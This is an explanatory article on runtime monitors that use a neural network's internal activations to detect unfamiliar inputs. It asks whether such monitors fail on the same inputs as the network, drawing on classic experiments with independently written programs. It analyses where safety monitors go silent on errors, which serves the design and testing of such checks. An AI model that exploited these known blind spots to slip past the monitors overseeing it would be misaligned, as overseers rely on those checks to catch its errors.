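# When a Neural Network's Own Activations Are Used to Detect Unfamiliar Inputs: Do the Network and Its Monitor Fail Together?

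## How a network's activations reveal unfamiliar inputs, and what correlated failure means

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and, for each input, either accepts the network's answer or raises an alarm. Engineers add one because a neural network returns an answer even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and those answers are often wrong but given with high confidence. After an alarm, a self-driving car can brake or hand control to the driver, and a diagnostic system can pass the scan to a doctor. Many monitors use numbers that the network already computes while it processes the input. This adds little computation and often works well, but the monitor and the network then share most of their processing steps, so they may fail on the same inputs.

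### From activations to an alarm

An image classifier, the most studied case, takes in an image as a list of pixel values and processes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are the activations. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using labelled examples until the last layer gives its highest value to the right class for nearly all of them. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes the early layers as holding the raw detail of the input and the later ones as holding its interpretation, with even less detail in the output.

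*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the classifier into two parts, which makes monitors easier to think about. A feature extractor e turns the input x into the activations of the second-to-last layer, e(x). A final layer c turns e(x) into one number per class, the logits. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive, add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. A monitor computes a single number, the score, from some of these values and compares it with a threshold. It accepts the input if the score is at or above the threshold and raises an alarm if the score is below it.

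The most common score is the softmax confidence, the highest class probability in the network's final output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Taken at face value, this number is misleading, since their classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence on random noise. But a monitor only needs the score to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, and it mostly did. The AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%, which means that a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still treats softmax confidence as the baseline to beat.

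Other scores use activations from earlier layers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran every training image through the finished network and stored the second-to-last layer's activations, scaling each image's list to length 1. For a new image, their monitor computes the same list, measures its straight-line distance to every stored one, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest (k was 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes). A large distance marks the input as unfamiliar. The designer sets the threshold using only familiar images, typically so that the monitor accepts 95% of them. This fixes the rate of false alarms on familiar images in advance, but not the rate at which the monitor misses unfamiliar ones.

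On the same CIFAR-10 network, with images from five other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs, softmax confidence missed 58% of them on average and the distance score missed 29%. The corresponding AUROCs were 91% and 95%, so a monitor can have an AUROC above 90% and still miss more than half of the inputs it should flag. Sun and colleagues then retrained the network with an objective that pulls images of the same class closer together in the activations, and the distance score's misses fell to 11%. The scoring rule was the same both times, so much of an internal monitor's quality depends on the network it reads.

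### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Those percentages all measure how well unfamiliar inputs were detected, not whether the network answered them wrongly, and the literature has often conflated the two. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines an ideal monitor for each task. An ideal unfamiliarity monitor raises an alarm exactly when the input comes from outside the training distribution, and an ideal error monitor does so exactly when the network's answer is wrong. The ideal unfamiliarity monitor depends only on the task and the training data, so two different networks trained on the same images would share it. The ideal error monitor changes with the network, because different networks make different mistakes.

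The two come apart in both directions. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step and recorded how often a network still classified them correctly:

| Brightness factor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

If images at factor 2 count as unfamiliar, a perfect unfamiliarity monitor rejects about four right answers for each wrong one. It also accepts all the original images, including the 6% that the network gets wrong. The point on this scale where "unfamiliar" should begin is also unclear, whereas "wrong" is usually easy to settle once someone has labelled the image. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers match only for inputs that belong to none of the network's classes, such as a frog shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, because every available answer is wrong.

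The same score can be used to detect a network's errors or to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which monitors for these two jobs use overlapping techniques but differ in their objectives and in how they are tested, and applies it to spotting runways from a landing aircraft. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tested softmax confidence on both jobs. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 93% for separating wrong answers from right ones and 96% for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Performance on the two jobs is not always this close. Shin and Kim report that distance scores designed for unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse than softmax confidence at finding errors.

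For safety, detecting the network's errors is what matters, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is a proxy for that. The proxy is practical because designers can fit an unfamiliarity monitor without examples of the failures they fear, and no such examples exist for inputs nobody foresaw.

### Counting joint failures

Software engineers met this arrangement long before neural networks. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, analyse a primary program that does the work and a checker that looks for its mistakes. On each input there are four possible outcomes: a right answer accepted, a right answer flagged (a false alarm), a wrong answer flagged, and a wrong answer accepted. The last is the joint failure, and its probability is

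P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(monitor silent given error).

The second factor is 1 minus the coverage, which is the share of the primary's failures that the checker catches. (In work on classifiers that may decline to answer, "coverage" usually means the share of inputs answered.) The formula is always true because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. People go wrong when they use the monitor's overall rate of silence instead of its rate of silence on the network's errors.

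Suppose a network receives 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and gets 400 wrong, and the monitor misses 200 of the 1,000. If errors and misses were independent, the network would get 40% of the 200 missed inputs wrong, giving 80 joint failures. But the two totals alone allow any number of joint failures from 0, if the network answered every missed input correctly, to 200, if it got them all wrong.

| Joint failures | Coverage | Wrong among accepted answers | Phi |
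|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | −0.41 |
| 80 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 160 | 60% | 80% | 0.41 |
| 200 | 50% | 100% | 0.61 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, here "the network is wrong" and "the monitor is silent". Take the row with 160 joint failures. The monitor catches the other 240 errors, accepts 40 right answers and raises 560 false alarms. Phi is the product of the two matching counts (wrong and silent, right and flagged) minus the product of the two mismatched ones, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

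(160 × 560 − 240 × 40) / √(400 × 600 × 200 × 800) ≈ 0.41.

With these totals, phi cannot exceed 0.61, because only 200 of the 400 errors could coincide with a miss. A phi of 0.41 is therefore two-thirds of the way from independence to the worst case, a stronger correlation than it may look. Because the maximum depends on the totals, phi values from experiments with different error rates are hard to compare, and it helps to report the raw counts with them.

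The same row also yields two "risks". Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish the chance that an accepted answer is wrong (160 of 200, or 80%) from the chance that any incoming input ends as a silent failure (160 of 1,000, or 16%). The 80% matters to a patient whose scan the system has just accepted. Traub and colleagues prefer the 16%, a joint probability, for comparing monitors because the 80% leaves out everything the monitor rejected.

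Popov and Strigini conclude that a checker's coverage is defined only relative to a specified primary, or at least a population of possible primaries. So an improvement to the primary can make the whole system worse. Suppose a repair removes a bug whose failures the checker caught, but introduces a rarer bug whose failures it misses. Undetected failures then become more common even though the primary fails less often.

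### Two meanings of independence

Eighty joint failures, the independent case, sounds like a good result. Whether it is depends on what the second component does.

Suppose that the second component is another program for the same task, wrong on 200 of the 1,000 inputs, and that the system is safe whenever at least one program is right. If the programs fail independently, the system fails on 80 inputs, compared with 200 for the better program alone. Designers of redundant systems would welcome that reduction, but experiments with independently written programs have shown that they cannot assume failures are independent.

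A monitor is useless if its flags are statistically independent of the network's errors. With 80 joint failures, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, the same share as among all the answers. Flagging four in five inputs at random would also catch 320 of the 400 errors, while rejecting 480 right answers. A useful monitor's acceptances are negatively correlated with the network's errors, and the top row of the table shows the ideal for this example. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) isolates the shortfall as "ranking regret", the accuracy lost purely by accepting the wrong inputs.

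At 160 joint failures, the monitor does worse than chance. It still cuts the number of wrong answers that get through from 400 to 160, so it has not made the system more dangerous overall. But an answer it accepts is now twice as likely to be wrong as an unmonitored one, so anyone who takes acceptance as reassurance is mistaken. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) scores a monitor separately on the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. If every error counts equally, those are the 240 errors caught, the 160 that remain and the 560 right answers rejected.

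The two meanings of correlated failure differ because "failure" means different things for a second program and a monitor. A second program fails when it gets the task wrong, whatever the first program did, but a monitor that raises no alarm fails only if the network is wrong at that moment. The monitor's alarms should therefore depend as closely as possible on the network's errors, while its own mistakes should have different causes from the network's. An internal monitor is well suited to the first requirement but seems poorly suited to the second.

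The correlation also depends on the mix of inputs, so a claim about correlated failure means little unless it specifies them. Suppose the example also includes 9,000 familiar inputs, of which the network gets 180 wrong and the monitor flags 5% at random. The alarms are then unrelated to errors within the familiar group and, in the 80-failure case, within the unfamiliar group too. Yet over all 10,000 inputs, the monitor flags 12.5% and catches 57% of the errors, with a phi of about −0.33, because errors are far more common among unfamiliar inputs. A monitor can therefore help detect errors overall even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones among the unfamiliar inputs.

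### Why they might fail together, and why they might not

An internal monitor that reads the second-to-last layer computes its score only from that layer's activations, e(x). If an unfamiliar input x and a familiar input x′ produce the same activations, so that e(x) = e(x′), the network gives both the same answer and the monitor gives both the same score. Changing the monitor's formula or threshold cannot separate them.

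Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes such near-matches likely. Training on cats and dogs encourages a classifier to learn features that distinguish the two, but not features that distinguish either from an airplane. An airplane with some of the cat features can therefore produce cat-like activations and be confidently classified as a cat. On their account, neither a distance score nor softmax confidence measures whether an input is unfamiliar. The first measures how far the activations are from those of the training data, and the second measures how sure the network is about which of its classes to choose. They see "no easy fix".

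However, the activations hold much more information than the output shows. The image classifier ViT-B/16 has 768 activations in its second-to-last layer, and softmax confidence compresses them into one number. Shin and Kim point out that, around any given input, a small change in the activations affects confidence to first order in only one of 768 directions. Small shifts in the other 767 leave it unchanged to first order. A distance score can detect such shifts, so it may flag a wrong answer that the network gives with full confidence. As Shin and Kim say, this shows only that there is room for extra information. Experiments are needed to determine whether those directions carry any information about errors.

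The two arguments are compatible because they concern errors that arise in different places. An internal monitor may be able to detect an error if the final layer produces a wrong output from activations that still mark the input as odd. But if earlier layers have already dropped whatever made the input odd, a monitor that reads later activations can't detect it. Reading an earlier layer recovers some of the lost detail but adds many more numbers, most of them irrelevant to the error, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement in the field on which layer to read.

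## What experiments with independently written programs found

Two programs that different people write from the same specification share no code, unlike a network and its internal monitor. Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied whether such programs still fail on the same inputs, usually by asking groups of students to each write their own version of the same program.

### Voting among separate programs

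In N-version programming, N teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on every input, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at UCLA adapted the idea from hardware, where two working copies of a circuit can outvote a third that has worn out. Identical copies of a program would all contain the same programming mistakes, so a different team has to write each version.

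Suppose that three programs each fail on a share p of inputs, and that they fail independently. At least two of them then fail together with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 1 in 1,000, the voting system's chance of failing is about 3 in a million, roughly 330 times lower than a single program's.

Two-program systems were already in service when Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) appeared. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways turned signals red if two programs disagreed. A majority vote is impossible with only two programs, so the second one acted as a monitor. Some advocates also expected to save money, and one proposal was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. If two programs were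 unlikely to contain the same mistake, engineers could also test them cheaply by running both on many inputs and treating any answer they agreed on as correct.

The method depended on separately written programs rarely failing together, which Avizienis called its "fundamental conjecture". Earlier experiments had not tested whether failures were statistically independent. In two of them, the experimenters assumed an output was correct whenever both programs agreed, so they could not have noticed when both made the same mistake.

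### The launch-interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, a task that came from an aerospace company. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program receives a set of parameters and up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, then combines the results by logical rules to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no values, including the launch decision. They counted a run as a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed.

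The students received fifteen worked examples for debugging and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been run on several million test cases in an earlier experiment. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about twenty years of service.

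Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst, version 22, failed on just under 1% of inputs. But they failed together far too often:

| Programs failing on the same input | Test cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

These add up to 1,255 cases. If the 27 programs had failed independently, their published failure rates imply there would have been about 127, so the actual number was about ten times as high. The excess is much greater for cases in which three or more programs failed. There were 704 of these, and the same calculation predicts about half a case.

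For their formal test, Knight and Leveson computed

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the number of cases with two or more failures, n is the million tests and P is the probability of such a case under independence. The result, z = 100.51, means that the count lay about a hundred standard deviations above its expected value. Anything over 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

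In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. This is evidence against the explanation that students at one university had learned the same bad habits from the same teachers.

In one pair, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on every input where version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Phi, the correlation coefficient from the previous section, is 0.59 for this pair, the highest value that the two totals allow. If version 20 had been the checker for version 8, it would have been wrong on every input where version 8 failed, so its coverage would have been zero. With the roles reversed, version 8 would have had the right answer on 613 of version 20's 936 failures, a coverage of 65%.

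Version 24, also from Irvine, would have been a better checker for version 8. It failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine Virginia programs, so it would have been right all 323 times that version 8 failed. Versions 20 and 24 were written under the same rules of separation, so knowing that a checker was written independently does little to predict how well it will catch a particular program's failures.

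### Where the shared mistakes came from

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which occurred in two or more programs. They describe two of these shared faults in detail.

The first fault arose where the specification required programs to compare angles, and four programmers compared the cosines instead. In exact arithmetic this works, because two angles between 0 and 180 degrees are equal exactly when their cosines are. But the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes near 0. For example, angles of 0 and 0.001 radians have cosines of 1 and 0.9999995, which a comparison to six digits treats as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs.

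The second concerns checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when measured at an end point and 180 degrees when measured at the middle point. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 37 times, and another failed 231 times, including on every input where the first failed.

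Knight and Leveson attribute the first mistake to the programmers' poor understanding of computer arithmetic and the second to their incomplete list of geometrical cases. The specification was correct on both points. Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and they judged that none of the common faults came from any remaining ambiguity. By contrast, Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) found that the specification was the main cause of common faults in most of the early experiments. In one project with experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland, it caused every fault that remained when the experimenters tested the programs against each other.

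Ordinary slips also survived the acceptance tests. One programmer typed y[i] instead of y[j], and the program failed 1,297 times. Another forgot to give a function a value on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Knight and Leveson class these faults as uncorrelated. The faults that programs shared were generally much more obscure. One of their hypotheses is that compilers and tests tend to remove random slips but leave common misconceptions. Another is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

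Programs that share a fault do not always fail together, though. Four programs contained the cosine fault, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programs can also fail together without sharing a fault, as Bishop shows with a mechanism called error masking. Suppose a program outputs "yes" if any one of several conditions is true, and it sometimes computes one of the conditions wrongly. The error affects the output only if all the other conditions are false. Let P₀ be the share of inputs for which they are all false. If two programs make internal errors independently, at rates a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀, so independence predicts joint failures at a rate of abP₀². But the same inputs expose the errors in both programs, so the actual rate is abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times as high. If P₀ is 10%, the programs fail together ten times as often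 as predicted, even though they have no mistake in common.

The launch-interceptor task has many such either-or conditions. Bishop suggests that it may be something of a worst case, and that masking alone could raise joint failures by a factor of ten or a hundred. The tenfold excess in Knight and Leveson's data is at the low end of that range.

### The dispute

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph defended N-version programming in a series of papers, arguing that the experiment had measured careless programming and not their method. Knight and Leveson quote the complaints at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics wrote that the programmers were students on a class project, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, that the teams had no formal rules for communication, and that a six-page specification left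 little room for diversity. They also claimed that UCLA's own study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages, had turned out differently. Only one pair was identical among the 82 faults its teams removed before acceptance.

The reply is angry and, on most of these points, persuasive. The 27 programs had an average failure rate of 0.07%, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson concede that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. The 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. Some of the programmers lived 3,000 miles apart, which should be enough isolation. Failures in the program written by a participant with more than ten years of professional experience correlated with failures in the program of a student who had none. The specification was short because it left out algorithms. UCLA's was 64 pages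 long because it prescribed many of them, which makes programs more alike.

The most important point in the reply is that the UCLA group had counted identical faults. For the reasons given above, a low count is weak evidence of how often programs fail together, and Knight and Leveson could find no failure rates for the six-language study and no test of independence. The faults found later are not reassuring either, since tests after acceptance found five more and two of them were an identical pair.

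Knight and Leveson treated a voting system as having failed whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways. Joseph objected that a wrong result gets through only if the errors match. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no result has failed too, and they are right about an aircraft that must keep flying. Joseph's objection matters more for monitors, because a monitor is supposed to interrupt the system. If two programs give different wrong answers, a checker that simply compares outputs will raise the alarm. Counts of joint failures therefore overstate how often such a checker would stay silent. Version 20 might have exposed some of version 8's 323 failures by giving a different wrong answer.

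It is hard to say how large the exaggeration was in this experiment. Knight and Leveson report that voting separately on each of the 241 values gave the same results as their original vote on all of them together. This suggests that programs that failed together usually had at least one wrong value in common, though they may have differed on other values.

### Later experiments

NASA then sponsored a bigger experiment with a different task. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on twenty programs written by sixty programmers from four universities. Knight and Kelly, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, were both co-authors. The programs estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, mounted in pairs on four faces of a half-octahedron, after working out which sensors are broken.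 According to Knight and Leveson, the NASA teams used a development method close to the one UCLA recommended, and the data again led to rejection of the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, examined the faults individually. To find a broken sensor, a program compares each pair of the four faces, which gives six comparisons. A fault on one face should upset the three comparisons that involve it. Noise can upset a fourth, and five programs from three universities did not handle that case properly, generally because their programmers had assumed it would never arise. The case is similar to an unfamiliar input for a neural network, since it was a situation the programmers had not planned for, and several of them overlooked it independently.

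The five programs, however, went wrong in different ways. One declared that the whole system had failed, while another found no failed face. Both answers were wrong, but a checker that compared them would have detected the disagreement. A third program went wrong in only three of the fifteen possible combinations of four upset comparisons. Two programs with a common blind spot can therefore both be wrong on the same input and still give different outputs, which exposes the error. An internal monitor that reads the same activations as the network's final layer is less likely to expose a shared failure in this way.

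Despite these findings, combining separately written programs can greatly reduce failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, took every possible trio of Knight and Leveson's programs and found that a two-out-of-three vote failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. Based on the individual failure rates, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often if the programs had failed independently.

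The gain from voting in the NASA experiment depended heavily on the state of the sensors. When one sensor had failed earlier and another failed during the run, a single program was wrong on 0.64% of inputs, and voting reduced this rate 64-fold. When one had failed earlier and no other failed, a single program was wrong on only 0.004% of inputs, and voting halved the rate. The gain also varied widely between trios of programs. Bishop reports that 60% to 80% of the NASA trios, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, but the average trio was only about four times better than a single program. Trios that contained similar faults lowered the average, and a tenth of all trios cut failures by a fifth or less.

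The evidence is mixed on whether diversity helps more as the programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose to 47 after nine. In the NASA data, by contrast, the gains tended to be smallest in the states where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance whether the gain will rise or fall.

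The most favourable results come from *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), in which 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote new versions of the NASA program from a corrected specification. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, with 57 joint failures, none involving more than two programs.

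The predictions below are for how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. They are calculated from each program's total in the tables of Cai and colleagues, who did not compare these joint failures with such predictions.

| Pair of programs | Joint failures | Predicted under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 |

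The total of 57 is slightly below the 63 that independence predicts. It combines pairs that behaved very differently, even though it resembles the result Avizienis had hoped for. Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as independence predicts, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together.

Versions 22 and 34 failed together more often than independence would predict because both failed mostly on inputs where a sensor broke during the run, which make up 27% of the tests. Assuming independence across all tests gives a prediction of 8 joint failures. Assuming it only within each sensor state and adding the results gives 23.5, close to the 25 that occurred, so the two programs failed nearly independently within each state.

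Cai and colleagues estimate the gain from a three-program system at 900 to 20,000 times, and at about 15,000 times by their simplest method. These figures are too high. The simple method divides the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as though each joint failure affected only one trio. But any two programs belong to 32 trios, and if both are wrong, they outvote the third program in every one. When all 32 trios are counted, the gain from majority voting is about 460 times. The range of 900 to 20,000 relies on a factor of eleven that comes from the same division.

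Even 460 is far above the gains in the other experiments, mainly, it seems, because so few of the programs had any faults left. Every joint failure involved version 34, whose programmers had written fixed answers for particular test cases into the code. Bishop calculates that if each program has a probability p of being fault-free, the chance that at least two in a trio are fault-free is p²(3 − 2p). At p = 50% this is also 50%, so a trio has no advantage over a single program. At 90% it is 97%, so diversity was most dependable when the individual programs were already likely to be fault-free.

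Failures of different programs can even be negatively correlated. Bishop and colleagues took early versions of the reactor-protection programs from the English, Norwegian and Finnish project and switched their faults on in pairs. Some pairs caused joint failures thousands of times more often than they would if the failures were independent, and others far less often. In the strongly negative cases, one program's error always turned a value into 1 and the other's always turned it into 0. Since only one of these values can be wrong for a given input, the two programs never failed together.

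### Programs that check themselves

The experiments described above compared finished outputs. In *The use of self checks and voting in software error detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990) tested checks that run inside a program and examine its intermediate values, which are much closer to an internal monitor. They used the launch-interceptor task again and recruited 24 programmers, who worked alone. Each programmer first wrote checks from the requirements specification without seeing any code, then received an existing program and added checks to it. Leveson and colleagues ran the modified programs and compared the errors that the checks detected with those that voting detected.

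Checks written from the specification alone were less effective than the same kind of check combined with others based on the code. Seeing the code helped on balance, even though a person who reads a program closely may absorb its author's assumptions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the combination also contained more checks.

By Bishop's count, voting found 18 of the 27 known faults in this study, and self-checks, which were more laborious, also found 18. Both methods must therefore have found at least nine of the same faults. The two sets probably differed, because the self-checks exposed faults that had escaped a vote among 28 versions on a million random inputs. Those 28 were evidently Knight and Leveson's 27 programs plus the gold program. Knight and Leveson had thought it very unlikely that a fault could go undetected by all of them.

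Leveson and colleagues attribute this success to the checks' access to the program's internal state, whereas voting examines only final results. A wrong intermediate value often has no effect on the output for a given input, which is called error masking. Voting on the output cannot detect such an error, but a check on the value itself can. Voting on intermediate values as well would require the programs to compute the same values in the same order, which would leave little reason to write more than one.

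This is the best evidence from conventional software that reading a system's internals can reveal errors that don't show in its outputs. The comparison with neural networks is limited because the 24 programmers knew from the specification and their own understanding of geometry what an intermediate value was supposed to be. A monitor that reads a network's activations can usually only compare them with those recorded on the training data.

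The checks were also unreliable. Some programmers were far better than others at writing them. Some checks that could have caught an error missed it because they were in the wrong place in the program, and many others raised false alarms.

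## Why separately built parts fail on the same inputs

Programs written in isolation from each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a short proof of this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their result explains how programs like Knight and Leveson's could fail together so often even though the programmers had no contact. Later researchers extended it to programs whose development is not fully separate, and that version also applies to a network and its internal monitor.

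### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that a development process might produce. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that such a program fails on input x. If 100 teams wrote the program and 19 of the results failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.19. Inputs also arrive at random, so a program's average chance of failing is E[θ], where E[ ] denotes an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs.

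Now draw two programs independently. On a fixed input x, one program's failure has no bearing on the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the estimate an engineer would get by multiplying the two average failure rates. Since a variance is never negative, the true probability is at least that high. It equals the estimate only if θ is the same on every input that can occur.

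Suppose that θ is 0.19 on the hardest tenth of the inputs and 0.01 on the rest. The average program then fails on 2.8% of inputs (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01). If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.028², or about 0.00078. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.19² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.0037, nearly five times as high.

This happens because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Before any program runs, the next input has a 10% chance of being hard. Once one program has failed on it, that chance rises to 0.019/0.028, or 68%. The second program's chance of failing on the same input therefore rises from 2.8% to 13%.

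Whether programs fail independently depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, so a low failure rate does not imply independence. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure and θ lies between 0.1 and 0.7 on the others. The average program fails on only 0.58% of inputs, but two programs fail together 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Bishop's error masking, described in the previous section, is another special case, in which θ has one fixed value on the inputs that expose an error and is zero on all the others. This produces the factor of 1/P₀.

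Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how uneven difficulty affects majority voting. They used a hypothetical population of programs that fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, with at most a tenth of the programs failing on any one input. A majority vote among five of these programs fails about 100 times less often than a single program. If their failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. If more than half of a population fails on an input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

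### Processes with different hard inputs

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both programs come from the same process. A project manager might require the two teams to use different languages, algorithms or testing methods, so that each process has its own difficulty function. On a fixed input both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

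P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

To see the effect, give process B the same numbers as before, 0.19 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.01 on the rest, and change only which tenth is hard:

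| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | P(both fail) | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00370 | +0.00292 |
| 50% | 0.00208 | +0.00130 |
| 10% | 0.00078 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.00046 | −0.00032 |

With no overlap, the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.19 × 0.01 for each of the two hard tenths, plus 0.8 × 0.01² for the remaining inputs. An overlap of 10%, which is what chance would produce, gives exactly the rate that independence predicts. In this example, complete overlap makes joint failures almost five times as common as they would be under independence, while no overlap reduces them by only about 40%.

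Negative covariance is hard to count on in practice. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the planted-error experiment rather contrived and know of no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. In a shorter paper, *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) expect failures to be positively correlated even in reactor-protection systems where one channel reads pressure and the other reads temperature, because a plant condition that is difficult to handle from pressure readings may also be difficult to handle from temperature readings.

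Using different processes is still a good choice if they are equally good. Littlewood and Miller proved that if two programs from process A would fail together as often as two from process B, then one from each will on average fail together no more often than that. This may not hold if one process is worse. For example, if process B's programs fail on 20% of inputs and every input is equally difficult for them, its covariance with process A is zero, but a program from each would fail together with probability 0.028 × 0.2 = 0.0056. Two programs from process A would fail together less often, with probability 0.0037, even though they have the same hard inputs.

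All these formulas give averages over programs that might have been written. A particular pair may behave quite differently, as Knight and Leveson's version 8 did with versions 20 and 24. The model can help someone decide how to build a system, but finding out how often two finished programs fail together requires testing them.

### When the parts share trained weights

The formula also applies to a network and its monitor, if "failure" means a wrong answer from the network and acceptance of the input by the monitor. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so the same recipe can produce different networks. θN(x) can therefore be the probability that a network trained by a given recipe gets x wrong, and θM(x) the probability that a monitor built for such a network accepts x.

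A monitor is meant to make the covariance negative, since a useful monitor is silent mainly on inputs that the network gets right. In the opening section's mixture of 9,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, θN rises from 0.02 on familiar inputs to 0.4 on unfamiliar ones, while θM falls from 0.95 to 0.2, giving a covariance of about −0.026.

Littlewood and Miller's formula requires the two parts to fail independently on each fixed input. This might be reasonable for a monitor built from a separately trained network, but an internal monitor reads activations that come from the same weights as the network's answer. *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) analyzes what happens when two programs are not developed in isolation from each other. It uses the term "common influence" for anything that varies by chance and affects both developments,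 such as a correction to the specification, the choice of compiler or a shared set of test cases. Each common influence can make the programs' failures dependent on each other, even when the input is fixed.

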